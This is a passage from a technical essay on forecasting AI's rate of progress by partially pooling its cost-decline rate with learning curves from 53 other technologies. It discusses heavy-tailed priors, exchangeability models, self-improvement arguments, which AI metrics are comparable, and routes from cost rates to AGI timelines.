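| Shrunk rate, volatility 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| Years to a thousandfold fall in cost | 8 | 6 |

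Changing the scale therefore does most of what outlier status was supposed to do, without any claim that AI is special.

The 0.74 also depends on the first step's assumption that noise is proportional to the rate, so that a slow technology would have a much quieter record than AI's. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies are more volatile, which supports this. If the standard error were 0.385 whatever the true rate, the log scale would not help. The estimate would average about 0.23, with a median of about 0.14, because most technologies would have rates near 0.07 and one of them could have a very noisy record. With the steady record, the noise assumption barely matters.

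The logarithms of the rates don't fit a normal distribution well either. A normal distribution would put about 12 of the 53 technologies between polyester fibre, at 0.12, and laser diodes, at 0.36, but none fall there. The collection looks more like 48 slow technologies and five fast ones, though that may partly reflect which industries published learning curves.

### What the tails of the distribution do

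If progress rates are normally distributed across technologies, with average a and spread b, the average pulls an estimate μ toward it with strength (μ − a)/b². This pull grows in proportion to the distance between them, without limit, so shrinkage moves an estimate by a fixed share of its distance from the average.

This can produce odd results. If AI's standard error were 0.154, the same as the spread between technologies, the estimate would be 0.60, halfway between 0.11 and 1.10 and more than three standard deviations from each. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020) calls this situation a conflict, because neither source of information supports the resulting estimate.

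The remedy is to give one source heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are less improbable under it. When the sources conflict badly, the estimate then follows the one with the lighter tails. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, traces this idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1961, with a formal theory by Philip Dawid in 1973, Bruce Hill in 1974 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979. O'Hagan and Luis Pericchi reviewed the field in 2012.

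The Cauchy distribution, which is the Student distribution with one degree of freedom, shows how this works. It has a centre a and a scale c, and its pull towards the centre is:

2 · (μ − a)/(c² + (μ − a)²)

The pull strengthens until the estimate is a distance c from the centre, and beyond that it fades. With a centre of 0.07 and a scale of 0.03, the distribution matches the median of the 53 rates and both quartiles (0.04 and 0.10). For a steady record, with a volatility of 0.20 over five yearly changes, the two populations shrink increasingly extreme technologies by these amounts:

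| Measured rate | Reduction under a normal population | Reduction under a Cauchy population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 2.00 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

AI's rate would come out at about 1.08.

If AI's record is noisy, heavy tails help much less. With a fixed standard error of 0.385, the Cauchy population gives an average estimate of 0.33, not far above the 0.25 from the normal one. The probability behind that average is split, with roughly a 30% chance that AI's true rate is at least as high as that of laser diodes and most of the rest close to the rates of ordinary chemicals. Five volatile years of data aren't enough to distinguish a true outlier from a slow technology that got lucky, whatever population shape the forecaster assumes.

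The forecast also depends on which level of the model has heavy tails. If the population has them, the estimate stays closer to AI's own record when that record conflicts with the group. If the yearly noise has them instead, the estimate stays closer to the group, because the model treats AI's five years as a freak run. Gagnon puts the heavy tails on the prior because he assumes that the data are trustworthy. Farmer and Lafond give some support for doing the same here, since they looked for heavy tails in their forecast errors and found little evidence of them. Very fast technologies are therefore easier to explain as a feature of the population than as extreme luck, though few of those forecasts came from fast technologies.

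An outlier can also distort the estimates for everything else. Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, calls a method non-robust if one observation can have an arbitrarily large effect on the result. He compared robust and non-robust models by raising a single data point step by step and refitting the line each time. Under a model with Student errors, the slope stabilized as the point moved away. The same problem arises if a forecaster adds AI to the 53 technologies before measuring their spread. The standard deviation rises from 0.154 to about 0.20, which weakens shrinkage for every technology, including AI. AI's estimate at the high volatility then rises from 0.25 to about 0.34, only because AI was included in the measured spread.

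Even Student tails may not be heavy enough to remove such an effect completely. *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (2016) proposes "super heavy-tailed" distributions so that outliers lose their influence on every parameter, including the spread. That would probably go too far for a collection in which five of 53 members are far from the rest, because it would discard most of the information about fast technologies.

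### A probability of standing alone

A heavy-tailed population distribution lets a forecaster reduce shrinkage gradually. Medical statisticians developed a more explicit method for basket trials, which test one drug on several groups of patients, called baskets. All the patients share a genetic feature, but the baskets may differ in, for example, the type of cancer. Response rates in small baskets are noisy, so pooling them helps, but the drug may work very differently in one basket than in the others.

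*How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* describes the exchangeability–nonexchangeability (EXNEX) model, which Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed. Each basket has some prior probability of being exchangeable with the others. If it is, the model shrinks its response rate towards the common average. If it isn't, the basket gets its own prior and borrows nothing. The data then update the probability. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* reports that the usual advice is to set every basket's prior probability to 0.5, since trial designers rarely know much about exchangeability in advance.

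For AI, the calculation needs one new assumption, namely what rate to expect of a technology that stands alone. Suppose any log rate between 0 and 3 is equally likely, from no progress to a twentyfold fall in cost every year. At the high volatility of 0.86, and again as an illustration:

1. If AI belongs to the group, its measured rate should vary around 0.11 with a variance of 0.0237 + 0.148, or 0.172. The probability density at 1.10 is then 0.055.
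2. If AI stands alone, the density is 1/3, or 0.33.
3. Starting from even odds, the probability that AI stands alone is 0.33/(0.33 + 0.055), or about 86%.

Weighting the two estimates, 1.10 and 0.25, by these probabilities gives an average of 0.98, so the outlier view nearly wins.

Even odds are hard to justify for technologies, however, because about one in ten in the collection lies far from the rest. Starting from a 10% chance that AI is an outlier gives a final probability of 40% instead of 86%, and lowers the average estimate to 0.59. With even odds, widening the range assumed for an outlier from 3 to 10 cuts the 86% to 64%, because a wider range spreads probability over more results and so gives less to the one observed. Perversely, someone who says only that AI could progress at any rate makes the outlier hypothesis harder to confirm.

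Trial designers can also estimate the weight from the data. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose-Finding Trials* (2025) does this by putting a prior on the probability of exchangeability. The other 53 technologies could help estimate that probability, but AI is a single case and can add very little.

The probabilities, 40% that AI stands alone and 60% that it belongs to the group, are more useful than the average rate. The average of 0.59 implies a thousandfold fall in cost in about 12 years, but neither hypothesis makes that likely, since the fall would take 6 years if AI stands alone and 28 if it belongs to the group.

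### Does AI speed up its own development?

The prior probability that AI is an outlier has to be based on something other than the cost series, and the main candidate is AI's ability to help build better AI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, list four features that make AI likely to be transformative. It is useful in nearly every sector, it substitutes for thinking instead of physical labour, it can act without human intervention, and it could improve itself. They argue that no earlier technology could autonomously accelerate its own development.

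They also point out that several measures of AI are improving faster than Moore's law. The smallest model able to solve a given hard challenge halves in size every three months, and the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months. These are annual log rates of 2.8 and 1.2. This alone does not make AI an outlier, because hard disks and DNA sequencing also improved faster than transistors.

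Self-improvement also has partial precedents. Chip designers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips, while progress continued at a fast but fairly steady rate of 0.50. A loop that needs no people would be new. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the early stages of the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted in 1964, while others see people using AI tools much as they have used other tools.

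*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. The group expects AI companies to adopt AI faster than other companies because they face little regulation and know how to use their own products. It expects progress to be continuous but very fast.

This argument supports forecasting with a rate that changes over time, rather than leaving AI's rate at 1.10. If the loop has not yet begun, it did not contribute to AI's past progress and gives no reason to exempt the past rate from shrinkage. The forecaster should shrink that rate and then allow for a later acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) interprets recent estimates for the AI company Anthropic as a sign that the loop has already begun. If so, a five-year average mixes slower years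 with faster ones, and 1.10 is probably too low. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he believes full automation of AI research is under way and would lead to a future that is nearly impossible to forecast. In that case, neither AI's own trend nor a group average is of much use.

The feedback could also be real but weak. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. On a simple reading, each gain in AI produces a further gain a tenth to a fifth as large, and these further gains add up to an extra 11% to 25%. If none of that effect were already in the record, AI's rate would rise from 1.10 to between 1.22 and 1.38, which is well within the uncertainty from five yearly changes. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*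 likewise accepts that AI improves itself but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff.

Naam still expects AI to progress extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. AI's rate of progress could therefore be an outlier even without an explosion, so rejecting the explosion does not by itself justify shrinking 1.10 to 0.25.

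### AI as an ordinary technology

The best-known opposing position sounds like an argument for pooling. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they aren't claiming that AI is minor.

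Their main claim, however, is about how quickly AI changes the economy. People take time to find uses for a technology, make it safe and reorganise work around it, however fast the underlying methods improve. Someone could agree with this and still forecast a threefold fall in cost every year. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, and the price of a kilowatt-hour explains only part of that delay.

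Narayanan and Kapoor give separate reasons to expect slower progress in methods. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but they doubt that this volume translates into progress. They cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. AI researchers also neglected neural networks for decades and have now relied on one design, the transformer, for most of a decade. The AI Futures Project replies that AI research is moving fast by every available measure, and that an intellectual rut is a future risk rather than a current problem. That reply is fair for the running example, because the measured rate already includes any effect of herding. Herding is therefore a reason to expect a slowdown only if it gets worse.

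Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument is that AI improves more slowly when it needs feedback from the real world. AlphaZero improved in hours by playing games against itself, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the limit must come from how inefficiently current systems learn from data. That may be right, but it isn't a reason to expect efficiency to improve at any particular rate. Neither argument bears much on the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability, where developers can test improvements cheaply. They matter more for how soon AI can do new things.

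In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He doubts that automating research tasks will be enough to break it. In a note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI performs, he says that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster, with unclear benefits to users. Individual scientists have likewise become more productive while science as a whole, by most measures, has slowed. He expects people to remain the bottleneck in the parts of the work that nobody can specify as a task.

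The precedent is a good reason to doubt that twice as much code means twice the progress, but a weaker reason to shrink the estimate of AI's rate. Costs in the running example fell threefold a year even with human bottlenecks present throughout the five recorded years. On the evidence so far, both camps have better arguments about whether AI's rate will change than about what it has been.

### Reference class tennis

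Both camps also appeal to history, but they can choose different comparisons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, coined the phrase "reference class tennis" for this kind of exchange. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* collects three predictions about self-improving AI, each based on a different class, and whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that the right class was obvious. One commenter put the idea among prophecies of a new world, which have a success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson put it among the great accelerations of growth, from animal brains to farming and industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky suggested that he could equally put it beside the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that anyone predicting business as usual would look foolish.

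He accepts some comparisons with past cases. Students who planned to finish their essays ten days early typically finished one day early, so a forecaster should ignore a new student's explanation of why this time is different. He argues that this works because the old cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other.

On that test, the cost curves do better than the great accelerations but not as well as the students. The full collection is already very mixed, since transistors differ from milk at least as much as AI differs from transistors, and its wide spread of rates reflects this. But 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals, which resemble each other far more than any of them resembles AI. And if self-improvement matters, none of the 53 has it to the same degree as AI. The collection can show how much rates vary between industries, but not what a closed loop of improvement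 would do.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had offered many arguments besides the growth record, that inside and outside views differ only by degree, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing-list exchange, includes a more practical suggestion to collect past cases and regress the outcome on their characteristics. The reply was that if no reference class is immediately obvious, nobody can make one up and call it an outside view. Regressing technologies' rates of progress on patent centrality is a version of that suggestion, and it leaves forecasters less room to pick a convenient class because the same rule applies to every technology.

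In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project recommends that people drop the term and say which method they are using. Much of what people call an outside view is an analogy with a few chosen events. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree mainly about the history of technological change. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, accepts that any single technology levels off, but claims that each successive one improves faster. If so, AI should progress faster than its predecessors because it came later, and a forecaster would have to pool technologies by date.

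Earlier claims of this kind give reason for caution. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Farmer and Lafond note that coal, after inflation, now costs about what it did in 1890. Coal output did grow exponentially, but it was the wrong measure for inferring progress in everything else.

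Partial pooling can limit how much a small group affects a forecast, though it can't stop the forecaster from choosing a convenient group. Yudkowsky's class has two earlier members. When a model estimates the spread of a normal population from two cases, the 95% interval runs from about half the measured spread to 32 times that spread. With so much uncertainty, the group has almost no effect, and the forecast depends almost entirely on AI's own five years of data. A class of 53 members gives a much better estimate of the spread, so the remaining dispute is whether AI belongs in that class.

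## Which measures of AI progress can be compared

Whether AI belongs with the 53 technologies depends partly on what its rate measures. Farmer and Lafond's collection mostly records the cost of one unit of something that stays the same, such as a transistor, a watt of solar capacity or a human-sized genome. A rate quoted for AI may measure the cost of computing power, the computing power a task needs, the price of reaching a given test score, the size of the largest training runs or the difficulty of the tasks that models can do. Current log rates for these measures range from 0.40 to above 2.5, and several of the measures aren't costs.

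### Computing power per dollar

AI chips are the part of AI most like the products in the collection. The research group Epoch AI divides the total processing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, a dollar bought 49% more processing power each year. That is a log rate of 0.40, with a 90% interval from 0.31 to 0.51, which puts AI chips between laser diodes (0.36) and computer memory (0.45). Over six decades, computing power per dollar has grown at a similar pace, about 1.5-fold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026).

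The unit is one operation per second, weighted by the number of bits it handles, and it means the same thing when the chips change. This matters because most of the improvement came from buyers switching to newer chips that do more per dollar. The price of one chip, Nvidia's H100, fell only from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, a log rate of 0.07 a year.

The record covers only three years and is uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. However, a longer comparison gives the same average log rate of 0.40 a year. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost at launch in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold in nine years.

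Epoch AI takes each chip's performance from its specification sheet, and real software may get much less out of it. Memory and the connections between chips also matter, especially for running AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's recent studies, the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. For running agents, a dollar's worth of hardware may therefore have improved at a higher rate than 0.40, at least in that year. The prices are also inconsistent, because Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips at their sale price but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturers. If spending shifted from Nvidia to Google, the series would show progress even if no chip had improved.

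### Computing power for a fixed result

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. One way to measure it is to count the operations needed to train a model that recognises images as well as AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Genewein and colleagues report that this number has fallen about threefold a year, a log rate of 1.10, the same as in the running example. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers found a similar rate for language models. A 2025 follow-up combined many benchmarks into one scale and raised the estimate to about sixfold a year (1.79), although Epoch AI describes the combined scale as "just an early attempt".

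Estimates from 2026 have not settled the matter. Genewein and colleagues use threefold as a conservative figure for training models and say the true rate may be higher. The March 2026 version of *The Price of Progress* also gives about threefold, but for running models.

These rates count operations, so a forecaster has to add the rate at which operations get cheaper to find how fast cost falls. Adding 0.40 to 1.10 gives 1.50, a 4.5-fold fall in cost each year. This total is fairer to compare with the price of sequencing a genome, which reflects every improvement in the machines and materials. If the estimates are right, the 1.10 in the running example is somewhat low as a rate for AI's total cost.

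### The price of a fixed score

People who use AI pay for answers and don't care how many operations went into them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a measure that fits this, which is the lowest spending at which a model reaches a chosen score on a test. Tracking that spending over time gives something very like an ordinary cost curve, with the cost of reaching the score in place of the cost per watt.

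Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which is 13-fold a year, or a log rate of 2.56. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that AI's price has fallen four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing power, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity in the century to 1973.

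These multiples must be ratios of log rates, because dividing 13 by 18 would mean that batteries became more expensive. They imply log rates of about 0.64 for DNA sequencing, 0.43 for computing power, 0.14 for batteries and 0.05 for electricity. The rate for DNA sequencing is lower than the 0.84 in Farmer and Lafond's table, presumably because the two series cover different years. Ratios of yearly factors can be very different from ratios of log rates. Genewein and colleagues describe threefold algorithmic progress as about twice the rate of Moore's law, which is the result of dividing 3 by 1.5, but the ratio of the log rates is 2.7.

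Other estimates of the same kind differ widely. In 2025, Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* finds that prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year (1.61 to 2.30 in natural logs) for models at the frontier of price and performance between April 2024 and November 2025.

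Much of the gap comes from the unit being priced. Companies charge for AI by the token, a fragment of a word, and the older estimates tracked the price per token. But newer models often reason at length before they answer, so they use many more tokens on the same question, and the price per token doesn't measure the price of an answer. *The Price of Progress* instead calculates the price of completing a whole test by multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens each model used. It then regresses the logarithm of that price on the date and the score, so the coefficient on the date gives the yearly fall in price at a fixed score. The largest sample, for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices from 93 models, while the one for software engineering has only 21 prices from 19 models.

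Even with the better unit, there is no single rate. On GPQA Diamond, the price of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year and the price of the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. In log rates, these are 3.43 and 0.53, and the lower one is about the rate for transistors. Part of the reason may be that, as METR points out, a score has no price until a model can achieve it. The first model to do so is usually large and expensive, so a new price series starts near its peak and has a lot of room to fall. Averaging the bands mixes these new series with older ones.

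Retail prices can also fall when costs don't. Suppose a company charges three times its costs in one year and 1.2 times its costs two years later, with costs unchanged. The price has fallen 2.5-fold, a log rate of 0.46 a year, nearly as fast as the price of transistors. That fall can't happen again, because the margin has almost gone. *The Price of Progress* deals with this by looking separately at models whose weights anyone can download. Any hosting company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Prices for these models fell somewhat more slowly than prices for closed ones, and dividing out the improvement in hardware left the threefold algorithmic gain. Farmer and Lafond's collection also mixes prices with costs, and some of its volatility comes from margins. But swings in margins average out over 30 years of solar prices and not over two or three years of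 AI prices.

Tracking the cheapest price also favours models that are better at the test than at other tasks. At each date, the calculation picks the cheapest model above a threshold, which a model can reach by being good in general or by suiting that benchmark. Some models may have seen the questions during training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists this among the growing problems with benchmarks, along with faulty questions. In a review it cites, the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on another. In *The Price of Progress*, the fall in price is smaller by almost a factor of two when the sample includes all models instead of only those on the frontier. The paper attributes this to other developers optimising for other things, such as speed. That may be right,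 but the faster rate still comes from models selected for doing well on the measure.

One problem makes the fall look slower than it is. A new model that only matches an old one's score on a science test may write better code or handle much longer documents, and the fixed score doesn't measure those improvements. The net effect is hard to know, but most of the other problems make the fall look faster than it is.

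### Growth that money buys

Buyers who always want the best model are paying more over time. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks has risen between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. OpenAI, for instance, spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose about half as fast when cost is held constant.

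The computing power used to train developers' largest models also reflects both better technology and higher spending. It has grown fivefold a year, a log rate of 1.61, and Epoch AI puts the growth in training cost at 3.5-fold, or 1.25. Spending therefore accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth. The remaining 0.36 is close to the 0.40 by which chips improve per dollar. Comparing 1.61 with the log rate for solar modules is misleading, just as it would be wrong to say that solar technology had improved twofold because a country bought twice as many panels. For a cost forecast, training compute is an input, as cumulative production is in Wright's law.

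Genewein and colleagues combine three trends into a measure of "effective compute". Each year, hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as many dollars on it, and algorithms get 3 times as much out of each operation. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. The multiplication is sound because each factor measures something the others leave out, and the result is useful for estimating how much AI companies will be able to do. It is too high as a rate of technological progress, because spending growth accounts for 0.92 of its log rate of 2.42. Excluding spending growth, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. They also warn that the uncertainty in each factor carries over to the product. With the sixfold estimate of algorithmic progress, effective compute would grow more than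 22-fold a year.

Forecasters can easily count the same improvement twice by multiplying factors that overlap. Roodman's 13-fold fall in price already includes cheaper chips, better algorithms and thinner margins, so multiplying it by 1.5 for hardware and by 3 for algorithms would count both improvements twice and give a 58-fold fall. Similarly, the fivefold growth in training compute already includes the growth in spending, so the two can't be multiplied together.

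### Scores with no cost

METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for them. O'Neill and colleagues report that this horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a log rate of 1.19 per year, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. They conclude that AI models are becoming more than three times as capable each year and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years.

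The horizon is measured in hours, so its growth rate is meaningful, but treating that rate as the growth rate of capability requires an assumption about how the two are related. If a model's usefulness grew with the square root of its horizon, the log rate of usefulness would be 0.59, and if it grew with the square, 2.4. Nobody knows which is closer. The horizon also leaves out cost, because in the original measurements models had token limits high enough for their success rates to level off, as METR notes. Reaching the same horizon may cost much more with one model than with another.

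A growth rate is less meaningful for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, so it can track models after they saturate older tests. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150.

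A different choice would have given a different percentage growth. A gain of 14 points from GPT-5's 150 is 9%, but if Epoch AI had set the two models at 30 and 50, the same gain would be 28%. The ratio of 14 to 6 would be the same under any such choice, just as one warming trend is twice another in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. So the ECI can show that AI is improving faster than it did before, but not whether it is improving faster than transistors. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected benchmark scores.

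### The measures side by side

| Measure | Period | Change per year | Log rate | Is it a cost per constant unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 1980–2013 | price falls 9.5% | 0.10 | yes, a watt of capacity |
| Transistors | 38 years | price falls 39% | 0.50 | yes, one transistor |
| DNA sequencing | 13 years | price falls 57% | 0.84 | yes, one human-sized genome |
| AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.49-fold more per dollar | 0.40 | yes, one operation per second at peak |
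| Algorithmic efficiency, older estimate | about a decade | 3-fold fewer operations | 1.10 | no, it counts operations per result |
| Algorithmic efficiency, 2025 estimate | recent models | 6-fold fewer operations | 1.79 | no, it counts operations per result |
| Price of a fixed score, *The Price of Progress* | 2024–2025 | price falls 5-fold to 10-fold | 1.61–2.30 | in form, but the unit is a test score |
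| Price of a fixed score, Roodman | since 2023 | price falls 13-fold | 2.56 | in form, but the unit is a test score |
| Training compute | since 2020 | grows 5-fold | 1.61 | no, it is mostly spending |
| Effective compute | about a decade | grows about 10-fold | 2.30 | no, it includes spending |
| METR's time horizon | 2019–2025 | grows 3.3-fold | 1.19 | no, it leaves out cost |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | since September 2024 | gains 14 points | none | no, the scale is arbitrary |

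Only the chips and the two price series can be used directly in a model that pools AI with the 53 technologies. AI chips look like an ordinary fast technology, about 2 standard deviations above the average technology on the logarithmic scale. But the price of a score looks like an outlier, since Roodman's price series is 4.2 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.2 for the running example.

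The choice between them can matter more than the choice of pooling method. As an illustration, suppose that each series consists of three yearly changes with a volatility of 0.20, and that a forecaster shrinks both towards the average of 0.11:

1. The squared standard error is 0.20²/3, or 0.0133.
2. The weight on AI's own rate is 0.0237/(0.0237 + 0.0133), or 0.64.
3. For chips, the shrunk rate is 0.11 + 0.64 · (0.40 − 0.11), or 0.30. For the price of a fixed score, it is 0.11 + 0.64 · (2.56 − 0.11), or 1.68.

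A thousandfold fall in cost would take 23 years at the rate for chips and 4 years at the rate for the price of a fixed score. Both forecasts could be correct, because they are about different things. The price of a fixed score is the better guide to what AI will cost to use because it includes every source of improvement, but its unit is unreliable, so the forecast needs a much wider margin of error. The rate for chips is better for forecasting the cost of a data centre.

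### From a cost rate to a date

Many people want these trends for a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. A cost rate gives a date only with two further numbers:

years to wait = ln(cost now / cost needed) / log rate

If AGI existed today at 1,000 times the price that would make it useful, it would reach that price in 6.3 years at a log rate of 1.10, or in 2.7 years at Roodman's 2.56. With a gap of 10 times, the waits would be 2.1 and 0.9 years, and with a gap of a million times, 12.6 and 5.4 years. Halving the uncertainty about the rate would therefore do little to help a forecaster who doesn't know whether the gap is 10 times or a million times.

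The larger difficulty is that AGI may have no current cost. As with any score that no model has reached, no amount of money buys AGI from a system incapable of it, so a cost trend has no starting point. Cost trends describe how existing abilities get cheaper and don't give the date when a new one will appear.

Genewein and colleagues apply the trend to the cost of a fixed workload, which is a use it can support. If that cost falls fourfold a year, a job that takes $1 billion of computing power today will take about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They argue that this would turn much of the cognitive work that AI can already do into a commodity, even if frontier models stopped improving. Their argument doesn't require a threshold for AGI because it starts from what today's best systems can do.

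Capability scores avoid the problem of a missing price, but they have no threshold for AGI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 on the ECI in June 2026. At 14 points a year, a model would reach 180 in a little over a year and 250 in about six years, but neither score is defined as AGI. The underlying tests are also an uncertain guide to how well a model does real work. When Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

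### Using past technologies to estimate the chance of arrival

Other technologies can still inform a forecast of AGI, by a route that doesn't go through rates of improvement. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021), then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asks how likely people are to succeed in building an ambitious technology in a given year of trying. He starts from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

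1. AI research began in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance of success in the next year is 1/(64 + 2), or 1/66.
2. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 65/66 · 66/67 · … · 80/81. The terms in between cancel, leaving 65/81, or 0.80.
3. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20%.

Davidson rejects this answer because the rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year. He instead bases the first year's chance on classes of past technologies, including ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and developments that transformed work and society. He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. At 1 in 300, the record starts with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, so the chance in the year after 2020 is 1/364 and the chance by 2036 falls to 4%.

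Davidson also tries counting researcher-years or increases in computing power as trials. This raises his central estimates to 8% and 15% respectively, because both inputs were growing quickly and so would give more trials per year. A weighted mixture of the versions gives about 8% by 2036, and other choices he finds plausible give 1% to 18%. The chance assigned to the first trial matters most, and he says that choice is highly subjective.

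Cost curves and Davidson's classes therefore support different kinds of forecast. A partial-pooling model estimates how fast an existing technology improves, while Davidson's model estimates when a technology will first exist, without accounting for how close researchers have come. It counts any year without AGI as a failure, however much AI improved that year. Davidson offers his figure as a starting point that people should update with other evidence, and a great deal of evidence has accumulated since 2021.

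His definition of AGI combines the two approaches by requiring a program to match people at virtually any cognitive task for no more money than a person would cost. A system that could do all these tasks at 1,000 times a person's wage would not yet qualify. Once such a system existed, the cost trend would have a starting point and a target, and at a log rate of 1.10 the remaining wait would be about six years.

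## Whether a fast rate lasts

A forecast of a six-year wait at a log rate of 1.10 assumes that the rate stays constant for all six years. The pooled models also assume a constant rate for each technology. Some people dispute this assumption for AI because they expect progress to speed up as AI helps to build AI, and others because they expect it to slow as budgets and easy ideas run out.

### What a changing rate does to a pooled estimate

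Suppose the cost of a battery fell at a log rate of 0.20 for five years and 0.40 for the next five, with a volatility of 0.10. The ten-year average is 0.30, and its squared standard error is 0.01/10, or 0.001. The two-level model puts a weight of 0.96 on the battery's own record and estimates a rate of 0.29, give or take 0.03, a narrow range that includes neither of the battery's actual rates.

If the rate stays at 0.40, the forecast error grows by 0.11 in logs every year. After ten years the error is 1.1, and the battery costs about a third of the forecast price. Random shocks alone would typically produce an error of only 0.32 by then.

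The right correction depends on what kind of change it was:

1. The speed-up may be a temporary spell around a stable long-run rate. Suppose such spells vary by about 0.10. The record then contains only two of them, and the squared error rises to 0.01/2 + 0.001, or 0.006. The weight drops to 0.80 and the estimate to 0.26.
2. The speed-up may be permanent. The forecaster should then drop the first five years. The squared error from the last five is 0.002, the weight is 0.92 and the estimate is 0.38.

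The same ten prices therefore support an estimate of either 0.26 or 0.38. For the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used longer records, so large permanent changes in the rate of progress must have been fairly rare. The evidence on information technology and AI gives less reason to expect a fast rate to last.

### A century of faster-than-exponential progress

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) studies six series that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee assembled. The series track how well technologies store, transmit and process information, with and without an adjustment for price. Five begin in the nineteenth century, so they run from punch cards to optical disks, or from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. The study uses only record-breaking performances.

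Koh and Magee had fitted a constant exponential rate to each series. Nagy and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve, in which α and β set the starting level and the pace:

performance = (1 + λ · (α + β · t))^(1/λ)

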